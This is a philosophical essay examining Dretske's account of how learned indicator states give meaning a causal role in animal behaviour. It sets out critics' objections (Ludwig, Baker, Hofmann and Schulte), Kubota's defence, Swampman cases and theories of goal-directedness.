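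Lockery and Stich stress that the reward must depend on the outside condition as well as on the movement. If their rat got food whenever it pressed the lever, not only while the light was on, it would learn to press but would have no reason to wait for the light, and the state that indicates the light would not gain control of its paw. They also point out that a complete description of the rat's nerves would trace every step from the light to the movement of the paw without explaining why this rat presses when the light comes on and its identical twin doesn't. To explain that, we have to know how the two rats' pasts differed.

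A circuit that leads from an indicator to a movement need not have formed through learning. Richardson describes nerve cells in the owl's midbrain that fire only when a sound comes from a particular region of space. They send signals to another area, which helps turn the owl's head towards the sound. The cells are indicators and help cause a movement, but we cannot tell from this alone whether the owl learned to turn its head or inherited the connection. To show that the cells were recruited through learning, a biologist would have to find out how the connection formed.

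### A simple learning rule

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what C indicates during training. Let *w* be the strength of the bird's tendency to peck in a given condition, starting at 0. Let *r* be 1 if a peck brings food and 0 if it doesn't. After each peck, *w* changes by this rule:

*w* ← *w* + 0.2(*r* − *w*).

Each peck moves *w* a fifth of the way towards the latest result. The bird has one value of *w* for pecking when C is present and another for pecking when C is absent. In the first case below, C occurs only when there is a red pellet, and no other peck brings food. In the second case, C occurs at random, and half of all pecks bring food whether or not C is present. The figures for the second case are averages over many birds.

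| Pecks in the condition | C indicates pellets: C present | C indicates pellets: C absent | C is random: present or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.45 |

When C occurs at random, both values of *w* end up near 0.5. From 0.5, a reward raises *w* to 0.6 and a failure lowers it to 0.4. The bird still pecks fairly often, but C makes no lasting difference to when it pecks. The fact that C indicates pellets therefore explains why a bird pecks when C occurs and not otherwise, rather than simply why it pecks.

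The rule depends only on whether each peck brought food, and has no term for pellets or for indication. A long run of coincidences between C and the pellets would therefore have the same effect on *w* as indication did, which raises the further question of whether indication explained anything that the coincidences would not.

Lockery and Stich asked whether real nervous systems learn in roughly this way. In 1989 neurobiologists knew little about operant conditioning, in which animals learn from the results of their actions. They knew more about classical conditioning, in which animals learn to associate one event with another, as Pavlov's dogs associated a bell with food. The best-studied case was the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than 20 sensory nerve cells in the siphon, each responding to touch in a particular region,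 connect directly to the motor cells that withdraw the gill.

Experimenters paired activity in one of these sensory cells with a shock to the slug's tail. Afterwards, that cell produced a stronger withdrawal, while an unpaired cell did not. Physiologists traced the change to the synapse, the junction between the sensory cell and the motor cell. Lockery and Stich think this fits Dretske's account well, because a cell gains influence over the movement if the touch it indicates occurs with the shock.

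The training strengthened a connection that already existed, whereas an electrician who wires a thermostat to a heater creates a new one. Lockery and Stich argue that this difference does not affect Dretske's account. He has to explain why one indicator rather than another gained control of the movement, and he can do so whether a new fibre grew or an old synapse became stronger.

### What counts as a reward

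Which connections an animal keeps depends on what counts as a reward for it. A bird that got no pleasure or benefit from the pellets would not learn to peck at them. On every peck *r* would be 0, so *w* would stay at 0, even though C would still indicate red pellets just as reliably.

Dretske used this fact to explain desire. Ludwig reports that Dretske identified a pure desire for a stimulus R with an animal's tendency to connect an indicator to a movement M if M produces R when the indicator is present. Our bird has such a tendency for the taste of the pellets. Its pecking then has two complementary explanations, that C indicated a pellet was there and that the bird wanted the taste. We explain a man's trip to the kitchen in much the same way, by his belief that there is beer in the fridge and his desire for some.

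The bird probably inherited its taste for such food, and natural selection may well explain why birds with that taste are common. This does not by itself undermine Dretske's explanation of why C causes pecking in this bird, which requires only that the bird wanted the food during training, wherever that desire came from. But learning is less independent of evolution than it first appears, because the bird's ancestry helped determine what would count as success.

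Dretske's definition of desire fits the sea slug badly. The definition concerns a stimulus that the animal's movement produces, but the shock to the slug's tail comes regardless of what the slug does. If classical conditioning can recruit an indicator, as Lockery and Stich think, then recruitment does not always require a desire of this kind.

Ludwig's objection concerns what happens after training. A belief does not have one fixed effect on behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may return the insult, plan revenge or do nothing, depending on my temper and on what else I believe and want. The effects may also change from week to week. Dretske explains why C causes the movement that it came to cause during training. Ludwig argues that this does not explain why C might later cause a different movement. Suppose our bird now has chicks and carries the red pellets to its nest without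 eating them. The rewards it once got for pecking do not explain why C makes it do this.

Dretske could reply that learning gives C a more flexible role, making its effects depend on the bird's other states. Ludwig objects that simple reward would then no longer explain how C could acquire this role. A reward affects the bird by stimulating its body, and does so whatever distant condition C indicates. The learning rule can strengthen a link between C and pecking, but it cannot make C's effects suit every combination of C's meaning with the bird's other beliefs and desires.

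The account can easily allow for some flexibility. Training a bird only when it is hungry might connect pecking to the combination of C and hunger, so that a well-fed bird ignores the pellets. The open-ended effects of a belief about an insult are much harder to explain this way. Kubota (久保田, 2024), in *ドレツキ意味論の擁護*, a Japanese defence of Dretske's theory, notes that Dretske offered his account for basic perceptual beliefs and did not expect it to apply without changes to complex human beliefs. Ludwig's objection therefore weakens the claim about the bird less than it weakens the hope of extending that claim to the man who goes to the kitchen.

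### Selection within one animal

The learning rule looks much like natural selection, and Kubota describes operant learning as a selective process in which beneficial patterns of behaviour multiply and others decline. If natural selection can't explain why an individual moth has its wiring, learning may likewise seem unable to explain why an individual bird has its habits.

In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell (2003) treat the similarity as more than a loose comparison. They see evolution as one instance of a general form of explanation for why one thing fits another. They argue that if a process regularly satisfies some condition, it does so either by luck or because something selected for it. Any guidance the process had from the start would itself be due to luck or earlier selection. They count trial-and-error learning among their examples, but acknowledge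 that biologists agree less about it than about evolution.

Another of their examples suggests how Dretske can answer. When a toxin enters the body, the immune system produces many kinds of molecule and multiplies those that deactivate it. This selection among molecules changes the person even if it changes none of them. It explains why she is now immune when she was not before, because it took place inside her and her immunity consists in having many molecules of the right kind.

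Learning is this kind of selection. Rewards select among responses, but the habit we want to explain belongs to the bird, and the bird itself changes. Dretske can therefore accept that learning is a kind of selection and still call the explanation developmental.

Suppose that learning works by removing synapses. The cell that responds to red pellets might begin with ten connections, one of which leads to pecking, and lose the other nine because they bring no reward. This explains why the bird now responds to a pellet only by pecking. It doesn't explain why the surviving synapse leads to pecking, since it did so from the start, just as a moth that survives a bat already had its wiring before the attack. But the bird has the belief, not the synapse, and losing nine connections changes the bird. Selection among its synapses can therefore explain one of the bird's traits. In the sea slug, the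 synapse itself also changes, because training strengthens it.

A critic could treat a population of moths as a single thing that lasts for many generations. Bats remove some of its members, much as learning removes some of a brain's synapses, and this changes how the population responds to bat calls. If sorting can explain a bird's habits, it can explain a population's habits too. Dretske can agree, because the individual moths do the diving. This answer is sensible, but it depends heavily on whose behaviour we are explaining. The process of selection may be alike in the two cases. The learned connection has a different standing only because the bird that underwent the selection is also the bird that pecks.

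### Why only learning should count

Suppose three hypothetical birds peck when C occurs. The first learned to do so. The second hatched with C already connected to pecking, because ancestors in which such a state caused pecking ate more pellets than their rivals. In the third, a surgeon made the connection because she knew that C indicates red pellets. All three birds now find food equally well, and in each the connection exists partly because of what states like C indicate.

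Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, objected that Dretske had not shown why learning should be privileged over evolution and design. All three can bring an animal's internal states and behaviour into line with conditions in the world. If the result is the same, why should only the first bird peck because of what C means? Robert Cummins raised a similar objection the same year. As Kubota presents it, Cummins asked why an animal should need operant learning before it can have a belief.

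Both objections appeared in *Dretske and His Critics* (1991), a collection in which Dretske responded to every chapter. On his theory, the surgeon's bird is like the thermostat, because its connection depends on what somebody else believed, and the bird that hatched with the connection is like the moth. Only the first bird's connection depended directly on what the bird's own state indicated.

Dennett and Cummins can accept that the three histories differ, as these answers show, and still ask why this difference settles whether meaning matters. The twin rats lend some support to Dretske's remark to Dennett that beliefs and desires explain behaviour that an individual acquires during its own life. Because the twins have the same genes, inheritance can't explain why one presses at the light and the other doesn't, but what an internal state indicated during training can. Twin moths that both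 dive show no such difference to explain. However, the example shows only that learning explains differences between individuals that inheritance cannot, not that the meaning of an inherited state must be irrelevant to behaviour.

Butlin suggests another argument on Dretske's behalf, that an agent should be partly independent of the information that went into making it. A bird that learns a connection uses information from its own trials, while a bird that hatched with the connection relies on what selection built into it. The requirement captures something many people expect of an agent. Butlin grants it for the sake of his own argument but admits that it needs more justification.

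This independence is also a matter of degree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bird hatches with a weak connection from C to pecking, with *w* at 0.3. Three rewarded pecks raise it to 0.44, 0.55 and 0.64. Dretske can consistently say that what C indicated in this bird explains the rise from 0.3, while inheritance explains the starting point, but this makes the contrast between instinct and learning less sharp than his argument suggests. If training added only a little to a strong inherited connection, it would be odd to say that C's meaning had suddenly become relevant to all of the bird's pecking.

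Dretske later gave evolution a larger part in fixing meaning. Kubota points to a distinction in Dretske's *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) between two sources of an indicator function. A state may inherit its function from the system that produces it, and Dretske called such functions systemic. For example, if natural selection favoured a visual system because its states indicated the shapes of things, then a state that it produces for squares has the function of indicating a square. Other states have functions that are acquired, for instance through learning, rather than inherited from the system.

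Dretske used the distinction to separate perception from belief, giving systemic functions to experiences and acquired ones to beliefs. On this view, our bird could see a pellet as red before any training, but it could not yet believe that the pellet was red. This partly concedes Dennett's point, since an inherited system can now give its states meaning without learning. But the objection still applies to beliefs, and Kubota is not entirely convinced by Dretske's reasons for excluding them from the systemic group.

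### What the bird has learned

Kubota also doubts that learning gives the bird its belief about what is in front of it. His example is a pigeon that gets food by pecking a key when a lamp is red. The red light produces the same visual state in the pigeon before and after training, but that state makes the pigeon peck only after training. It therefore seems strange to say that training enabled the pigeon to believe "this is red". The pigeon seems to have learned something more like a rule, that pecking the key when the lamp is red brings food.

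Dretske said otherwise because he thought of a belief as an internal map "by means of which we steer", an idea that Lockery and Stich report he took from earlier philosophers. A state that has no influence on behaviour is not yet part of such a map, however well it indicates red. Training can turn the state into a belief by making it influence the pigeon's behaviour, without changing how the state arises. This works if we accept that definition of belief, but someone who thinks that an untrained pigeon can already believe that the lamp is red will not.

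To solve this problem, Kubota gives up the idea that learning alone gives beliefs their functions. He proposes that animals capable of conditioning inherit a system for learning rules. In each environment, the system puts the brain into a state suited to the rule that holds there. A pigeon that had to flap its wings at a blue lamp would end up in a different state from one that had to peck at a red lamp. These states would get their functions from the system, which would get its own function from natural selection.

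On this proposal, the pigeon's training explains why its brain is in one state rather than another, as Dretske wanted, but selection among the pigeon's ancestors helps determine what that state means. If selection can't explain why an individual has its traits, it can't explain why this pigeon has the system. Kubota defends Dretske's view that beliefs are states with indicator functions by abandoning Dretske's view that those functions must come from learning. Dennett and Cummins had asked for something close to this.

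Part of Kubota's motive is a mismatch between learning and the usual theory of biological functions, on which hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood. In operant learning, the bird keeps or drops patterns of behaviour. The indicator, C, existed before training and would have kept occurring without it. So any function that learning confers would seem to belong to the pattern of pecking at red pellets rather than to C.

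Dretske can answer that an item may owe its job to a process that did not create it. A woman may become an interpreter because she already speaks French. Her appointment explains why she has the job, but not why she exists or knows the language. In the same way, training explains why C has its role in pecking. The comparison makes sense of the word "recruitment", but shows that Dretske needs a different account of function from the one that fits hearts.

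It is also unclear which function the training confers. Lockery and Stich consider a rat whose presses bring food only during some flashes of a light. The rat owes its training to the rewarded flashes, so on Dretske's account its state would seem to represent only those. But the rat can't tell them from the others, and it presses at every flash. Lockery and Stich argue that, on any sensible theory of learning, the rat has learned about the light.

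The strict definition of indication lets Dretske answer this case. If some flashes bring no food, the rat's state can occur without a rewarded flash, so it never indicated rewarded flashes. It indicated the light, so it can acquire the function of indicating the light. But the same definition causes a problem if a bird ate a few harmless viceroys while learning to avoid monarchs. Its state would have indicated only "monarch or viceroy" during training and would acquire the function of indicating that, so the bird would make no mistake when it later avoided a viceroy.

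The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle drew on psychology to raise the same problem, arguing that the notion of function implicit in Dretske's account does not fit the findings on operant conditioning. She suggested that the notion could be repaired by looking at the changes that learning makes in the brain. But her conclusion left function with little to explain. In her view, we need to know only which conditions in the world occurred together with activity in a circuit, and which movement the circuit triggers. The animal's goals sometimes help to identify those conditions. For the bird, the conditions are the red pellets that were present when C occurred, and the movement is the pecking that C now causes. Dretske identified C's meaning with its function of indicating red pellets, but on Hardcastle's view we can explain the pecking without mentioning that function.

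## Whether the meaning explains or only the past correlation does

Dretske's case for learning rests on the claim that a trained animal acts because of what its internal state means. On his account, C has the function of indicating F and therefore means that F holds. C gets this function by coming to cause M. Several critics have argued that the function then comes too late to explain why C causes M.

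In Stich's summary of the theory, a rat's internal state comes to cause lever pressing because it indicates that a light is on, and from then on it has the function of indicating the light. The function is like the job of a woman who became an interpreter because she spoke French, in that her being an interpreter does not explain why she got the job.

Ludwig objects that if meaning is a function, as Dretske holds, it plays no part in connecting C to M. While training is forming that connection, C indicates F but does not yet have the function of indicating F. The connection therefore forms because C indicated F in the past.

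Dretske required that the fact that C indicates F help explain why C causes M. A trained rat seems to meet this requirement, but that doesn't show that the meaning matters, because the requirement is only a necessary condition and concerns indication rather than function. Dretske can still say that the rat's own past explains its pressing, whereas nothing the moth's cell indicated during the moth's life explains its dive. But he can no longer describe this as the difference between a meaning that matters and one that doesn't, because the function doesn't explain the connection in either animal.

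### Ludwig's substitution argument

Ludwig supports the objection with an argument about ordinary explanations. A woman who is asked why she opened the window might say that she wanted fresh air and thought opening the window would help. Her belief is part of this explanation. If Dretske's definition of what it is for a state to have such a content is correct, we should be able to substitute it for the belief and still have an explanation.

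With the word "recruited" spelled out, the definition is that C represents F if and only if C came to cause some bodily movement, and still causes it, because C indicated F. Applied to the bird that learned to peck at red pellets, Ludwig's argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever explains why C causes pecking also explains why C causes some bodily movement.
2. C causes pecking because C represents a red pellet. By the definition, this means that C causes pecking because of the fact that *C causes some bodily movement because C indicated red pellets*.
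3. So, by step 1, the fact in italics explains why C causes some bodily movement.
4. The fact in italics is the fact that C's having indicated red pellets explains why C causes some bodily movement.
5. So C causes some bodily movement because C's having indicated red pellets explains why C causes some bodily movement.

Ludwig calls the conclusion nonsense because it is false if it is true. If it is true, then the fact that C indicated red pellets in the past explains why C causes some movement. But then the explanation is that past indication, not the further fact that the past indication explains why C causes the movement.

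He thinks Dretske has confused facts that explain things with facts about what explains what. If a bridge falls because its steel was weak, the weak steel explains the fall, but the fact that weak steel explains the fall does not. This is too strict as a general rule. The fact that the bridge fell because of weak steel may well explain why the police arrested the supplier, but only because the police found out why the bridge fell. Nobody has to find out why C is connected to pecking before the bird can peck, so the exception doesn't help Dretske.

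The first step of the argument is open to doubt if Dretske's question is contrastive. A man may be eating cake rather than ice cream because the restaurant has run out of ice cream, but this doesn't explain why he is having dessert at all. Similarly, something might explain why C causes pecking rather than flapping without explaining why C causes any movement. But rejecting this step would not rescue the account. Ludwig himself points out that even if C came to cause some movement because it indicated red pellets, this leaves open whether the movement is pecking or flapping.

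Dretske could avoid the problem by changing the definition, so that C represents F whenever C indicated F in the past. That past indication could explain why C causes pecking. But almost everything that has existed for a while has indicated something, so tree stumps and puddles would have representations too. Ludwig concludes that if Dretske includes the explanatory relation in the definition, meaning cannot explain behaviour, and if he leaves it out, nearly everything has a meaning.

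When Ludwig presented an earlier version of his paper in 1991, Dretske replied that a state's meaning identifies the features that were causally responsible. Saying that C has the function of indicating red pellets implies that C indicated them and that this is how C got its role. Ludwig asks why we should then mention the meaning at all, rather than just what C indicated in the past.

One answer is that we often don't know the details. Somebody who says that a house burned down because of whatever the fire brigade named in its report tells us where to look for the cause, but the report did not cause the fire. Dretske's reply likewise shows why it is useful to mention beliefs, but it does not show that their meaning has the causal relevance he had found missing in the soprano's word.

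### Baker's circle and standby functions

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1991), in *Dretske on the explanatory role of belief*, also charged the theory with circularity. As Richardson reports her argument, Dretske is committed to two claims:

- C has its meaning because C's indicating F gave it a role in producing M.
- C has that role because of its meaning.

Dretske never put the first claim in those words. He said that C has its meaning because it has the function of indicating F, but Baker argued that C gets this function only by getting its role. Dretske can't give up the second claim either, since it is the claim that meaning matters. According to Baker, the circle often shows when Dretske writes "indicates" where his theory requires "has the function of indicating".

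Richardson found the same problem in Dretske's account of recruitment, the process by which C becomes a cause of M. Dretske sometimes explains C's recruitment by its meaning and sometimes the reverse. He said that C acquires its meaning at the same time as it is recruited. This doesn't help, because C would have to be recruited for a property that it did not have until it was recruited.

Richardson accepts Baker's criticism of the original theory but tries to repair the theory. He imagines a brain mechanism that keeps any state carrying information about the world, because such information is useful in general. The state need not affect behaviour yet. Its function is to remain available until the animal needs the information, which Richardson calls a "standby function". A state with this function already has a meaning, so its meaning could later explain how it came to cause a movement.

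The proposal needs a way to tell a state with a standby function from one that merely indicates something, since neither moves the body. Richardson's evidence comes from the growth of the nervous system. Human newborns have far more synapses than they will keep. Synapses that often carry signals from the senses become stable, and the nervous system gradually removes those that never do. For instance, a cat might have a state that would respond to perfectly square mice, but its brain would eventually eliminate that state because the cat will never meet one. Richardson infers that states in such a system have the job of indicating things, because the system removes those that don't indicate anything.

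Richardson uses two examples to answer a possible objection, that these states still owe their meaning to a role they might one day have in behaviour. In the first, a small prehistoric mammal has seen a pterodactyl overhead several times. Just after its brain stabilises a state that indicates pterodactyls, a tyrannosaur eats the last one. The state has its standby function even though no pterodactyl will ever set it off again. In the second, a sloth keeps meeting tree frogs, which are neither useful nor dangerous to it. The sloth can represent tree frogs even though it doesn't need to do anything about them.

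The examples separate meaning from behaviour, but the removal of unused synapses is weak evidence that the remaining ones have a function. In a river delta, channels that carry water stay open while the others fill with silt. The water level in an open channel may indicate how much rain has fallen upstream, but we would not say that indicating rain is the channel's function.

A further difficulty remains even if standby functions exist. Richardson proposes that some mechanisms in the brain give states their meaning and that more sophisticated ones later recruit those states because of that meaning. Dretske had given Baker a similar answer, that the role C's meaning explains is different from the role that gave C its meaning. Baker denied that Dretske could say this while deriving meaning from C's role in behaviour. Richardson's proposal removes that restriction.

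But suppose that C already has the function of indicating red pellets in one bird, while in another bird it indicates them just as reliably without having any function. We train both birds to call to their chicks when C occurs. If calling brings the same rewards, both birds will learn at the same rate, because the rewards depend on whether a pellet is there when C occurs, not on whether C has a function. Richardson could stipulate a mechanism that connects only states with standby functions to movements. But such a mechanism would presumably respond to a synapse's stability, so a synapse that had become stable by chance would do equally well.

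### Indication and coincidence

The critics so far have accepted that C's past indicating explains why C causes M. Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, deny this too. They agree with Ludwig that facts about information are better candidates to explain the connection than facts about function, but argue that even the information doesn't explain it. C and F only need to have occurred together during training for C to gain control of M.

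C indicates F only if C depends on F, but two things can occur together by accident. Kubota illustrates the objection with a blindfolded pigeon that gets food by pecking a key while a red lamp is on. The pigeon can't see the lamp, but by chance its wing itches exactly when the lamp is lit. The pigeon would learn to peck when its wing itched, although the itch indicates nothing about the lamp. Hallucinating a red lamp whenever the real one was lit would have the same effect.

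Hofmann and Schulte apply the point to normal training. When a sighted pigeon learns to peck at the red lamp, its visual state indicates the lamp. But the state also occurs together with the lit lamp, and the blindfolded pigeon shows that co-occurrence alone is enough for learning. They conclude that co-occurrence explains the connection in both pigeons and that indication plays no part in explaining it. Kubota considers this problem more urgent than the old dispute about which content a belief has. If Hofmann and Schulte are right, no state ever acquires the kind of function that Dretske identified with belief.

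This objection to Dretske relies on a test like the one that first made meaning seem causally irrelevant. If the soprano's note had no meaning but was otherwise unchanged, the glass would still break. Similarly, if the pigeon's training included the same coincidences but no indication, the pigeon would still learn.

However, the two cases differ in what produced the feature we hold fixed. The dependence of the pigeon's visual state on the lamp produced the co-occurrences, whereas the meaning of the soprano's word didn't produce the pitch of her note. Suppose a gambler wins a fortune because his loaded die comes up six ten times in a row. He would have won just as much if a fair die had done the same, though the chance of that is only about one in 60 million. The loading still helps explain why he won, because it explains the run of sixes.

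The pigeon's itch also matches the lamp by luck. If the lamp is on in half of all intervals and the itch independently occurs in half of them, the chance that they match for twenty intervals is about one in a million. A visual state that indicates whether the lamp is on matches it every time. That the state indicates this explains why it kept matching the lamp for long enough to train the pigeon.

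Hofmann and Schulte could reply that the pigeon's eye and optic nerve explain the coincidences, as a weight inside the die explains the sixes, and that "indication" is only a name for what the eye and nerve achieve. This is partly right, since no force called indication acts on the pigeon. But a description of the eye explains the training only if it shows that the visual state would not occur without the lamp, and that dependence is indication. The objection shows that learning does not require indication, but not that indication explains nothing when it is present. It does put indication one step further from the behaviour than Dretske suggested.

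### Moving the function to the system

Kubota accepts the objection to learning but defends Dretske in another way. He proposes that beliefs get their indicator functions from an inherited belief-forming system, which gets its own function from natural selection.

His reason is that selection would not have favoured such a system on the basis of mere coincidence. Pecking at a red light may bring food in one place and electrify the floor in another. A system that produced the pecking habit at random, whichever place the pigeon was in, would not reliably help it survive. For selection to favour the system, its states had to depend on the rule that held where the pigeon lived. Hofmann and Schulte themselves suggest, in a footnote, that information might have some explanatory role when selection favours a whole representational system.

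Kubota admits that a coincidence might, by a miracle, last through countless generations, but answers that Dretske could loosen the definition of indication to include it. But this would also support counting the blindfolded pigeon's case as indication. It is unclear why an unbroken run of accidents could count over a million years when a shorter run could not count over an afternoon. Selection usually involves many more trials than learning, so coincidence is less likely to explain its results, but this is a difference of degree.

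Natural selection can't have given people a system for recognising everything they have beliefs about, so Kubota adds cultural selection. A child learns to say "That's a tiger" from her parents at the zoo or from a picture book. If she says it when no tiger is there, her parents correct her, and she loses the tendency to say it then. Faulty tendencies therefore die out, and other children acquire the ones that depend on a tiger being there. Kubota limits this account to beliefs about what a person perceives, because a believer in a conspiracy theory may have no critics nearby or may not listen to them. Kubota also leaves open how the child acquires the concept of a tiger, which involves knowing what kind of animal it is.

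The proposal reverses Dretske's ranking of learning and selection. Dretske thought that selection could give a state a function but that only learning could make its meaning relevant to what an individual does. Kubota holds that training is too brief to give a state any indicator function, and that the function has to come from selection.

This may establish that meaningful states exist, which is Kubota's main aim, but it does less to make their meaning relevant. It avoids Baker's circle, because a state can get its function from the system without first causing a movement. But we would still explain why a particular pigeon pecks at the red lamp by describing its training, in which pecking at that lamp brought food. If the Negative View holds for the pigeon as it does for the moth, the system's function explains why such systems became common, but not why this pigeon pecks.

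The child at the zoo is a better case in this respect, because her parents' corrections change her during her own life. But her parents correct her because they believe there is no tiger in front of her. As with the thermostat, somebody else's belief has shaped the connection. Cultural selection can explain how one person's beliefs come to match another's, but it can't be what first makes a belief's meaning matter.

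### New behaviour

Ludwig objects that training a bird to peck when C occurs does not explain what C makes it do later, when its other beliefs and desires have changed. He argues that a broader description of the behaviour, such as "tying one's shoes" for many different finger movements, would not solve this, because a belief has no single kind of effect at any level of description. The only description that would cover all the effects of the belief that somebody has insulted you is "whatever this belief causes", and no process could recruit a brain state for an effect defined that way.

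The philosopher Andrew Melnyk also objected that Dretske's account could not cover novel behaviour. Dretske (1996), in *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, admitted that he had not extended it to such behaviour, but said that this could be done and pointed to the last part of his 1988 book.

New behaviour could help Dretske with the circularity problem. When the trained bird first carries a pellet to its chicks, C already has its meaning, so the meaning comes early enough to explain the carrying.

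Ludwig's objection implies that the rewards for pecking do not explain the carrying. C acquires its meaning too late to explain the effects that the original learning explains, and that learning doesn't explain the new effects C has once it has its meaning. Dretske needs a further process that makes those new effects suit C's meaning.

Such a process might combine C with a state indicating hungry chicks and produce a response suited to both. But the process would respond to the states' physical properties, and Dretske would have to explain why its responses fit what the states mean. If the bird inherited the process, selection would presumably be part of that explanation. If the bird learned it, the learning would have to involve more than a reward that strengthens one movement.

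Hilbert argues in *Content, intention, and explanation* that sequences of behaviour raise a related problem. Even if Dretske can explain single pieces of behaviour, he has difficulty with a series of steps that form a coherent whole. Some sequences are chains, in which the animal's internal structure fits its surroundings so well that the steps come in the right order. A rat might climb a ladder when it sees one, pull a chain at the top, and press a lever that pulling it uncovers. Each result sets off the next movement, so a separate learned connection for each step would be enough.

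Other sequences don't work like this. For example, a woman might clear a shelf for a television that she plans to buy next week. Clearing the shelf doesn't help her buy it, and there is no television in the room to trigger the movement. Her action makes sense only on the assumption that she will get one. A list of learned links between states and movements doesn't account for this unless Dretske can also explain how her plan governs them.

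### Duplicates without a history

On Dretske's theory, meaning depends on the past, whichever process produces it. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and forming, by accident, an exact physical duplicate of a human being. This creature, known as Swampman, would talk, walk to the fridge and look for beer just as the original person would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything.

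Many people find it obvious that Swampman has thoughts, but theories that base meaning on biological functions, including Dretske's, imply that at first he has none (Lalor, 1998, *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*). *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers sympathetic to a scientific account of the mind, in which this conflict was the most important reason for not accepting such theories.

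Lalor defends these theories with an example. Suppose a blood clot blocks an artery in a man's heart, and at that moment a duplicate of him forms. The man's heart exists to pump blood and is failing to do so, but the duplicate's heart doesn't exist for anything, so it isn't failing at anything. If the same holds for brain states, the duplicate's brain states can't be in error, and states that can't be in error have no meaning. Defenders of these theories add that they are trying to find out what representation is, not to analyse our ordinary concept of it, so a strong intuition about Swampman need not count against the theories.

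Ludwig describes a similar case, a man who has existed for only five minutes but whose behaviour we would still explain by his reasons. If someone objects that nobody could have thoughts after so short a history, Ludwig allows the man thirty years instead, provided that he did not get his dispositions by the kind of recruitment that Dretske describes. Ludwig takes the fact that we can easily imagine such a person as evidence that thoughts do not require that history. The evidence is not very strong, since we can also easily imagine that water has a different chemical make-up. But it does show that explaining behaviour by reasons does not obviously commit us to a story about learning.

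Dretske agrees that C sets off M through its physical properties alone, so he expects a duplicate to move in the same way. He also accepts that a state without the right history has no indicator function. But he denies that the same explanation applies to both individuals. C causes pressing in a trained rat because of what happened in training, and in the rat's duplicate because of an accident. Similarly, two thermostats may be identical even though an electrician wired one and a falling tool happened to connect the other.

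This is a reasonable answer, but someone who thinks that selection makes meaning relevant can give it too. An ordinary moth and its accidental duplicate would both dive, and they too would have their wiring for different reasons. If the duplicate moth shows that ancestry is irrelevant to the dive, then the duplicate rat shows that training is irrelevant to the pressing. Dretske therefore can't use duplicates to rank learning above selection. He has to rely on the claim that training explains an individual's wiring and selection does not.

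A duplicate soon acquires a history of its own. According to Lalor, Millikan and Neander held that Swampman could not begin to learn, because learning depends on perceptual abilities that get their functions from evolution. On their view, he could only go through something that resembled learning and end up with states that resembled beliefs. But Dretske's account in *Explaining Behavior* treats a basic desire as a tendency to form connections, so an accidental duplicate of our trained bird would want the taste of pellets from the start, before it had any belief about where they were.

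Lalor himself thinks a single act can be enough for meaning. In his example, a man's duplicate comes into existence while the man is waving away a fly. If there is also a fly near the duplicate, he follows it with his eyes and goes on waving. If there is none, he stops. Lalor argues that the duplicate's states are about the fly as soon as the fly has helped to keep them going. If something moved the duplicate to a different planet at every instant, so that he never completed an act of perception, his states would be about nothing. On this view, meaning requires some causal contact with the surroundings, but not evolution or a period of training.

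Lalor's idea can be applied to the duplicate bird over a few minutes of feeding. The duplicate starts, by accident, with the same strong tendency to peck (0.89) that the original bird acquired in ten trials. Under the simple learning rule used earlier, three pecks without food would lower this to about 0.46. If the tendency stays high, that is because C still occurs only when there is a pellet. So what C indicates soon helps explain why C keeps causing pecking, although it played no part in creating the connection. In the duplicate moth, by contrast, the connection would last even if no bat ever came.

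## When a mechanism is goal-directed

A moth that dives away from a bat seems to have a goal, even if Dretske is right that the meaning of its ear cell's firing plays no part in the dive. A guided missile that follows a swerving aircraft seems to have one too, though few people would credit a missile with beliefs. We call behaviour goal-directed when it occurs because it tends to bring about a certain result, and this "because" can mean at least three things:

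- **Self-correcting behaviour** reaches the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances.
- **Behaviour with a function** exists because such behaviour had a certain effect in the past, or because a designer wanted that effect.
- **Behaviour governed by meaning** occurs because an internal state causes it, and the state causes it because of what it means.

Dretske's argument about selection and learning concerns only behaviour governed by meaning.

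### Reaching an end despite disturbances

Self-correction involves two abilities, which Fulda calls persistence and plasticity in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*. A persistent system keeps to its course when something disturbs it, and a plastic one changes course to allow for the disturbance. A missile shows persistence when it returns to its path after a gust knocks it off, and plasticity when it takes a new path because the target aircraft has turned. Fulda's own example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if the gazelle had run straight on, so would the cheetah. Knowing the goal tells us what the cheetah would have done in each case, even though its muscles would have worked differently.

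The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended an account of this kind in 1977. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes one of his examples, the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%. The account avoids an old puzzle about how a future result could cause what happens now, because parts that already exist do the correcting. Explaining goals by intentions would also avoid the puzzle, since people form intentions before they act, but Nagel pointed out that a tadpole growing into a frog has nothing much like an intention.

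A marble in a bowl is a problem for this account. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever we release it, and returns there if we push it. Nagel added a condition to exclude processes that simply follow from a physical law, but Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure.

The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it towards an endpoint. Self-correction through feedback makes the process more precise but is not essential. The program may be closed, with instructions fixed by the genes, or open to modification by experience. Mayr's account therefore counts both the moth's dive and a bird's learned pecking as goal-directed, though Dretske saw a sharp difference between them. Nagel objected that the knee jerk also follows a program, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. The moth's dive may be closer to the knee jerk than to the cheetah's chase, because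 if the moth only folds its wings and drops, it makes no adjustment when the bat follows it down.

The end that a system corrects towards can also differ from the effect that explains why the behaviour exists. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial lights show that the plankton are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought that the function of this movement was to maintain their oxygen supply, whereas Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators. Either way, the behaviour exists because of a benefit that usually goes with a certain level of light, and plankton under a lamp would continue to follow the light even when doing so brought them no benefit.

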